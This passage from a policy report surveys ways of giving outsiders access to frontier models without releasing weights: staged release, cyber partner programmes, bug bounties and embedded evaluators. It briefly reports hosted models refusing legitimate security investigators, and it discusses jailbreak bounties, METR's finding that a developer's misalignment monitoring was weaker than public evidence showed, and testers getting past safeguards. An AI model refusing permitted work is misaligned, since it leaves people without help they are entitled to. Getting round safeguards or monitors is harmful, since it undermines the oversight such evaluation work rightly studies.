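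The incident is also a single case. Nobody ran the same logs through a hosted model with its safeguards relaxed, so it is unknown whether GLM-5.2 did the work better or worse than Opus would have. Nobody has published how often hosted models refuse legitimate investigators. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has its own powerful computers and staff who run open models professionally. It also has a commercial interest in open models, although it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

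A provider can remove this kind of obstacle without publishing any weights. The Record reported that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users its leading models without the restrictive filters, but too late to help during the attack. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way around the safeguards, and that security teams should keep a tested model of their own in reserve until one does. Such a model has to run on the defender's machines, but its weights need not be public, since a developer could license them to selected organisations.

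The benefit of releasing a model also depends on what else is available. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have looked for a substitute, and DeepSeek V4-Pro had been available for about three months. Nobody has tested whether V4-Pro could have read the logs just as well. If it could, the defence benefited from having capable open models in general, and the release of GLM-5.2 in particular added little.

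## Letting outsiders test a model without publishing it

OpenAI's programme for trusted users, which Hugging Face joined after the break-in, is one of several arrangements between releasing a model's weights and giving outsiders no access. These arrangements differ in who gets access, what they may examine, and whether they may publish what they find.

| Arrangement | Who may look | At what | May they publish? |
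|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Anyone | A smaller or hosted version first, the full weights later | Yes |
| Partner programme | Organisations the developer approves | Mostly other software, with the model as a tool | Usually once the software's owner has had time to fix the flaw |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who qualifies and accepts the terms | The hosted model or the developer's systems | Depends on the terms, which may require secrecy |
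| Embedded evaluators | A few people from outside organisations | Unreleased models and internal documents | Yes, minus what the developer removes |
| Open weights | Anyone | The weights, on their own machines | Yes |

### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with about 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version.

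OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2 and let a few research institutions study the larger ones before publishing them. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to generate extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. It published the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

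The delay probably prevented little harm. The two Brown University students published their copy in August, so anyone who wanted a comparable model waited about six months rather than nine. No known wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release, which suggests there was little to prevent. The delay mainly produced information about the model, but OpenAI had not decided in advance what information would have stopped the release.

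Casper and colleagues still recommend staged release for open-weight models, because a developer that starts with partial access can notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. Staged release also gives outsiders time to find problems, but the developer has to be willing to act on them. The stages have become much shorter. Kimi K3's hosted stage lasted eleven days. The British and American institutes published their warning about the model during those eleven days, and Moonshot AI still released the weights on the date it had promised.

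### Partner programmes for models that can hack

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 as a way to use Claude Mythos Preview for defence without releasing it. The project started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage practice attacks on their own systems.

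In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme that security teams can apply to join. The scheme has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

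CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak, OpenAI's rival programme, as more open than Glasswing but still carefully gated, with three tiers of model. OpenAI had begun a limited preview of a specialised model on 7 May, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August some members received a successor that refuses fewer high-risk tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

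Daybreak also serves organisations that don't use the model directly. Security companies can build it into the products and services they sell, and ITPro reported that only those companies keep direct access. OpenAI says that in managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result. A rural hospital with no security team could benefit this way, but it would have no one to run the model if OpenAI published the weights.

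Both programmes address the argument that defenders need powerful tools. They do much less to address the argument that outsiders must be able to find a model's own flaws, because partners mostly use the model to examine other software. Partners may notice the model behaving badly, but they didn't join to look for that.

#### What outsiders can check

Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs. Either Cloudflare or the model rated 400 of them as serious. Outsiders can't count how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, because most of the work happens inside the partners' own software. Anthropic's public dashboard covers only its separate scanning of open-source projects.

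In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The secrecy protects users while a flaw is unpatched, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the programme works.

Even the published figures are hard to reconcile. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with the list of individual findings that Anthropic publishes beside it. In September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the list showed 202 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November the counts were 629 and 217, and that Anthropic had not answered questions about the gap. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic publishes a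 finding's details on the list only when its waiting period ends. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the count.

Garrity also found that Claude overrated the severity of the flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities. The delay also made some reports redundant, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic told them.

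### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse that Trump's June order called for opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), companies and agencies report software flaws to it, and the government helps verify them, reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders what to fix first. Inside Privacy notes that the order assigned the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer.

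Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not require anyone to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because a central store of unpatched flaws is at least as attractive to spies as the database that the 2023 Brookings commentary warned about.

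Companies may also hesitate to report their vulnerabilities. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer's warning that a bank that does so could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

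In August the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, released a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with validation, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Identifying duplicates is a modest service, but it may be the most useful one. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries on Anthropic's list were duplicates, and sorting those out once, centrally, would spare maintainers a good deal of work. But the launch announcement included no figures on repairs, and the order's mandate covers flaws in software, so it doesn't give testers a new place to report flaws in a model.

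CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing an unnamed source, that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would let the White House approve which companies receive new models. A White House official replied that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". If the source was right, a researcher who wanted early access would need approval from both the developer and the government.

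### When a head start works

A defender-first window, in which selected defenders have a model before the public does, helps only if they turn access into protection before attackers get something as good. Commey calculates the chance of this as

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, so they take 1/μ years on average. As before, λS is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. The window lasts τ (tau) years and ends with public release.

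The formula gives the chance that the defenders finish before adversaries have a substitute and before the window closes. The chance that the defenders finish around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and integrating over the window gives the formula. The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the chance that the defenders would finish first if there were no time limit, and the part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

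Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months on average to find substitutes (λS = 4). For a one-year window, the fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the bracket is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. The chance of success is therefore about 11%, and keeping the window open forever would barely raise it.

At Commey's baseline rates, μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the bracket is 1 − e^(−3.45), or 0.968, so the chance is about 70%. The middle rows of the table keep those faster defenders but use the four-to-seven-month lag that the British institute measured for open-weight hacking models.

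| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Three-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 months | 4 months | 34% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 months | 7 months | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |

Beyond a year, extra time adds almost nothing in any row. Faster defence does help, so Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and covered open-source components, rather than to a date. Where nobody can patch the weakness, as with people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the phone, μ is close to zero and a head start achieves very little.

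Nobody knows μ for Glasswing. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, which were a small minority of those reported. It also leaves out the time spent checking a finding before reporting it and installing the patch afterwards, both of which the formula includes.

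Slightly more is known about the adversaries' progress. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos on browser exploits about five months after Glasswing began. One company's result on one skill does not prove the forecast wrong, but defenders who planned on a full year had less time than they thought.

Commey's formula represents protection as a single event and leaves out faulty fixes, uneven installation and leaks from the chosen defenders, any of which would lower the real chance of success. Attackers try to steal access from outsiders who have it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

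The formula also doesn't account for who is outside the window. Anthropic partly solved this by choosing organisations whose software many others use, since one repair protects everyone who installs it. It estimated that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, when about 200 had them.

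### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and it is the closest a developer can come to open scrutiny without releasing a model's weights. The terms can still be restrictive. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten dangerous biology questions. It chose the participants from applicants and had them sign a nondisclosure agreement. Publishing a working prompt would have been reckless, but under those terms the public learns only what OpenAI chooses to disclose.

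People who test a hosted model without an invitation take a legal risk. Developers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so testers may lose their accounts or be sued for doing what safety research requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

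In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly. The policy requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which leaves them to bear the risk where the law is unclear. It also excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions.

American law only partly protects outside testers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also defines research in terms of security flaws, so testing a model for political bias or flattery might not qualify. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for people who test generative AI. It concluded that the obstacles they described came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from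 the copyright provision at issue.

Someone who has downloaded a model has no account to lose and can test it without telling anyone. This is an advantage of open weights, although the developer of a hosted model could provide much of it with a binding promise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside organisations have tested some models before release for years. OpenAI says it has supported such tests on early versions since GPT-4. Access became much deeper in 2026, when companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also explained how they monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public version.

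Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

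#### Fewer testers who see more

Critics of these arrangements can point out that chosen testers are few, depend on the developer for access and may not say everything they know. Six METR staff work inside Anthropic, while thousands of people signed up for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

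Redactions can be minor. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, later listed what METR had cut: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone, but added that the review was not meant as robust formal oversight.

Redactions can also be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sound, but it left readers unable to see most of the support for METR's estimate.

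But chosen testers can see things that no public user of a hosted model can. To review a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR lists this evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and tries to mark where non-public material shaped its conclusions.

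This access has produced criticism that outsiders could not have made without it. In October METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that the report did not settle whether the models might pursue aims their developer never intended. After seeing examples withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Downloading a model's weights would not have revealed this either, since it concerns how the company monitors its models.

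The two kinds of testing therefore find different things, and a sceptic can repeat only the tests of open weights. Readers have to trust METR when it reports on evidence it is not allowed to publish.

Embedded evaluation also requires a developer that agrees to it, which CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models did not.
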